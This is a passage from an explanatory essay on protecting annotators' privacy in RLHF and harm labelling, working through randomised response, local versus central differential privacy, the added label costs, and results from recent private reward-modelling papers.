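Secure computation adds no noise, so in principle the combined labels are as good as with the ordinary method. But annotators' computers have to stay available for every round. Only the annotator knows her own error rates, so the developer can't retrain or remove someone who is doing badly. An annotator could also lie about her error rates. If she claimed to be right 99.9% of the time, she would get a weight of 6.9 and could outvote three people like Ana. To prevent this, the developer would need something like AVeCQ's proofs that each calculation is correct.

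### Randomised response

Annotators don't need to toss a coin to use randomised response. For a yes/no harm label, software on the annotator's own device would keep her answer with probability

q = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and flip it otherwise. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. The chance of recording "harmful" is e^ε times as high if she chose "harmful" as if she chose "harmless". When ε is zero, the two chances are equal and the recorded label reveals nothing. When ε is 1, q is 73.1%, so the software flips about 27% of labels.

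A developer can't correct any single label, but it can correct the overall rate because it knows how often the software flips answers. If a share p of annotators choose "harmful", the expected share of recorded "harmful" labels is

λ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

The developer can solve this for p:

p = (λ − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

For instance, if 60% of 1,000 annotators consider a joke harmful and ε is 1, the developer should expect about 546 "harmful" labels. The developer then recovers the original share by calculating (0.546 − 0.269) / 0.462, which gives 60%.

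The correction also magnifies chance variation, because the developer divides by 2q − 1, which is less than one. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is

λ(1 − λ) / (n(2q − 1)²)

When p is close to one half, so is λ, and the variance is 0.25 / (n(2q − 1)²). Without randomisation it would be 0.25 / n. To get the same precision, the developer therefore needs more labels by a factor of

1 / (2q − 1)² = ((e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1))²

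At ε = 1 this is (3.718 / 1.718)², or about 4.7. At ε = 3 it is (21.09 / 19.09)², or about 1.2.

| ε | Labels kept | Labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with no flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 401 times |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 16.7 times |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.2 times |

An ε of 3 adds less noise to the labels than an ε of 1, but it protects the annotator much less. Suppose her manager thinks it equally likely that she judged a joke about the company's owner harmful or harmless. After seeing the recorded label, he can be 95% sure of her real judgment at ε = 3 and 73% sure at ε = 1.

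Rare judgements also require more extra labels than the table suggests. If only 5% of annotators call a post harmful, the developer needs about 20 times as many labels at ε = 1 as it would without random flipping, and 2.2 times as many at ε = 3. At ε = 1, most of the recorded "harmful" labels would be "harmless" labels that had been flipped, which would make the few real objections hard to measure.

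### Ratings and test questions under noise

Randomised response also works with more than two options. With K options, the software keeps the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. On a five-point harm scale with ε = 1, the software would keep only about 40% of true ratings.

*Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that keeps more labels intact by using prior knowledge of the likely answer. Suppose a model predicts that an annotator will rate a post 4 with probability 45%, 5 with probability 40%, and 1, 2 or 3 with probability 5% each. The method would drop the three unlikely ratings and randomise between 4 and 5. If the prediction is right, the recorded rating matches the true one 62% of the time, with the same ε.

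This method would be a poor choice for a developer who wants to hear from people who disagree. If an annotator privately rates the post 1, the method can only record a 4 or a 5, which replaces her opinion with one the model predicted.

Noise also interferes with quality checks. Suppose a careful annotator passes 95% of test questions and someone who guesses passes 50%. After randomisation at ε = 1, they would appear to pass 71% and 50%. On 20 test questions, the developer would expect 14 correct answers from the careful annotator instead of 19, and 10 from the guesser as before, and could easily confuse the two. Damle and colleagues reject noise for this reason, since most quality scores compare a worker's answer with the final one. According to *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (2018), adding noise directly to workers' answers can produce errors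 that grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

A developer could leave the noise off test questions that ask only for facts, such as which medicine a chatbot recommended. Annotators would have to trust that the developer hadn't classed a political joke as a test question.

### Who adds the noise

Randomised response satisfies *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one record or person. Whom this protects an annotator from depends on where the noise is added. In the local version, each annotator's device randomises her label before anyone else sees it. In the central version, the developer collects the true labels and adds noise while training the model. Central noise protects an annotator from people who study the finished model, but not from a manager or reviewer who can open the original labels.

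Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, worked out what each version costs when a developer trains a reward model on comparisons. They assumed that a score is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, and asked how far the estimated weights would be from the true ones after n comparisons. Ignoring constants, privacy adds an error of about

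- (1 / (e^ε − 1)) × √(d / n) in the local version
- (a factor that depends on d) / (εn) in the central version

The ordinary error from having limited data also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the developer collects 100 times as many comparisons, the ordinary error and the local privacy error both fall to a tenth, while the central privacy error falls to a hundredth. With enough data, the central privacy error becomes negligible, but local privacy, which protects annotators from the developer, still increases the total error by the same factor.

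The developer also has to account for the flips in training. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A, its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale is 0.41, but the lead calculated from labels randomised at ε = 1 would be 0.19. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the standard correction for flips was guaranteed to work only when ε was above a certain threshold, so they designed a training procedure that works at any ε, though they tested it only on synthetic data.

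Later theory is more encouraging about large datasets. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how quickly a system learns to choose the best answer to each prompt. They found that protecting the labels with noise doesn't change the leading rate at which mistakes disappear as the dataset grows without limit. This result doesn't show how many labels a developer would need.

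RLHF may also give annotators some protection without added noise. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point during RLHF, and the resulting model chooses its answers partly at random. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that, under certain assumptions about the data, a sampled answer is already differentially private. However, the guarantee covers only one sampled answer, and a chatbot gives millions, each of which could reveal a little more. It also does not hide the labels from the developer.

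### What happens to the trained models

In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) tried local randomised response on real preference data. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpful assistants. Their theory contains the same factor as the calculation above, so n randomised labels are worth about n × ((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))² ordinary ones. The third column of the table below applies this formula to their dataset.

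| Model | ε | Equivalent number of ordinary labels | Win rate on test comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 53.8% |
| Trained on randomised labels | 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Trained on randomised labels | 0.5 | 2,329 | 55.4% |
| Trained on randomised labels | 2 | 22,517 | 60.7% |
| Trained on ordinary labels, by another method | – | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the developer would have paid for almost 39,000 labels and learned about as much as from a hundred ordinary ones, so it isn't surprising that the model didn't improve. The small gain at ε = 0.5 could be chance, since there were only 2,313 test comparisons. At ε = 2, the model clearly improved, but by less than half as much as the model trained on ordinary labels. Noise may not explain the whole gap, because that model was trained with a different method, and Wu and colleagues suspect their own method was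 too cautious.

Those experiments protect only the label. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, point out that the prompt can be sensitive too, as when a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area asks about Parkinson's medication. Their method therefore protects the whole record, including the prompt, both answers and the label. This matters most when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as in PRISM.

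Cho and Sun use the central version and add noise only while training the reward model. The private reward model then picks the best of several answers from a public language model, so the language model never trains on the private records. They trained on 32,000 comparisons and tested on 8,000. Their reward model scored the preferred answer higher 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2, compared with 50% for guessing and about 52–53% for two methods that add noise to the language model's own training.

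The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Cho and Sun inferred the other two systems' preferences from the probability each system assigned to each answer. The small improvement between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 suggests noise was not the main limit on their own method. They trained only a simple final layer on a fixed model, and think this layer had already learned most of what it could.

One of their examples also shows that harm labels can't steer a system that chooses among ready-made answers towards a safe answer the language model hasn't produced. When a user asked for a chief executive's phone number, the language model sometimes refused and sometimes made one up. The reward model picked an invented number when it had two or four candidate answers, and a refusal when it had eight or more.

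### One label and two hundred labels

The methods in the last two sections limit what anyone can learn from a single label or record. But annotators often give hundreds of labels, and the protection weakens with each one. Suppose an annotator always finds jokes about the governing party harmless, and her device randomises each label at ε = 1. One recorded label leaves her manager 73% sure of her view. If he sees nine of her labels on such jokes and assumes the majority reflect her view, he will be right 93% of the time. After 200 labels, about 146 will be "harmless", and he can be practically certain.

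To protect all the labels together, the developer has to divide ε among them. If each annotator gives m labels, the device keeps each one with probability

e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m))

The table shows what this does to a project with 1,000 annotators and a total ε of 1 for each person.

| Labels per annotator | Labels collected | Chance of keeping each label | Equivalent number of ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
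| 1 | 1,000 | 73.1% | 214 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 52.5% | 25 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 50.5% | 5 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 50.1% | 1 |

The developer learns less by asking each person 200 questions than by asking each person one. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for reward models in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. If each person gives m labels, the error of randomised response grows with √m, even though more data should reduce it.

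They propose a central method, AUP-RLHF, that protects everything one person contributed. At each step of training, it does the following:

1. It picks a random group of annotators.
2. For each annotator, it works out how her labels would change the reward model and averages those changes into a single proposed update.
3. It checks whether most of the annotators' updates are similar, and stops if they aren't.
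4. It removes updates that are unlike most of the others.
5. It averages the rest, adds noise and changes the reward model.

Averaging over many labels makes each person's update steadier, so honest annotators' updates should lie closer together. The method can then add less noise and still hide any one person. In theory, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels each person gives.

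Zhang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who contributed 50 labels each. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the model before preference training. At ε = 8, the trained model won 63% of the comparisons. At ε = 3, it won only 39%, so the training had made the model worse. The other private methods they tested also stayed below 50% at ε = 3.

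An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee because, apart from a small allowed chance of failure, it only prevents a change to all of one person's labels from making any particular trained model more than about 3,000 times as likely. The new method's advantage over a simpler method that also protects whole users depended on the setting. At ε = 3 with 50 labels per user, the new method needed less than half as much noise (0.46 versus 1.18), but at ε = 1 the two needed about the same amount.

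Step 4 may exclude annotators who hold minority views about harm. The method always drops an annotator if fewer than half of the group have updates close to hers, and always keeps her if at least two thirds do. It could therefore drop members of a small religious group who see more harm in jokes about their religion, whenever those jokes make up much of their work. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of labels per user, so their users may have differed less in their opinions than real annotators do.

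A developer that wants local protection could instead use the first row of the table and ask many people for one label each. Recruitment and identity checks would then cost more, and one label per person would be too few to tell who is careful.

### What the noise doesn't hide

Label privacy hides which label an annotator gave, but not that she took part. Ghazi and colleagues define it by comparing two datasets that are identical except for one label, and they treat everything else as known. An annotator's employer, or anyone who sees her screen, may still learn that she spent a month reading sexual or violent material. In some families and countries, that discovery could harm her more than the discovery of any label she gave. The guarantee also doesn't cover written reasons. The retired head of the diabetes clinic would be just as easy to recognise from hers if the software had flipped half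 her labels.

Differential privacy also doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If a project finds that 95% of annotators from one religion consider a cartoon harmful, someone with a colleague of that religion can guess what she thinks, whether or not she took part.

These methods can make annotators more candid only if annotators trust them. The most direct evidence on trust in randomised response is the survey mentioned earlier, in which fewer than a quarter of respondents believed the method made them completely anonymous. *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys* (Jann, Krumpal and Wolter, 2019) describes the findings on how well randomised response and similar techniques work as "mixed and often inconclusive". None of this research shows whether people who judge chatbot answers would trust randomised response.

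Annotators might trust randomization by software less than a coin they toss themselves. A survey respondent who tosses a coin can see how it lands, though she may still refuse to say "yes" when the rules tell her to. An annotator whose device randomly flips her label can't break the rules, but she has to trust that the flipping is random and that nobody saw her original answer. Separated records are easier to explain, since "the developer doesn't have your name" requires no mathematics, but she still has to take the company's word for it.

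If annotators don't trust the noise in randomised response to hide their answers, it makes the estimate less precise without reducing bias. Suppose 40% of annotators privately find a joke harmful, and a quarter of the rest say "harmful" to please a reviewer. The measured rate is then 55%. If they do the same under randomised response, the correction removes the effect of the random flips but not of the wish to please the reviewer, so the estimate is still 55%, with a larger margin of error.

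If randomised response made everyone candid, the number of labels would determine whether the noise was worth adding. The table compares typical errors at ε = 1, including the bias and chance variation.

| Labels on the question | Ordinary labels, some not candid | Randomised labels, all candid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 15 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

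As with careless annotators, collecting more labels reduces the noise but not a shared bias. Randomised response therefore works better for estimating what a whole workforce thinks of a type of joke than for judging single posts, provided that annotators believe their answers are safe.
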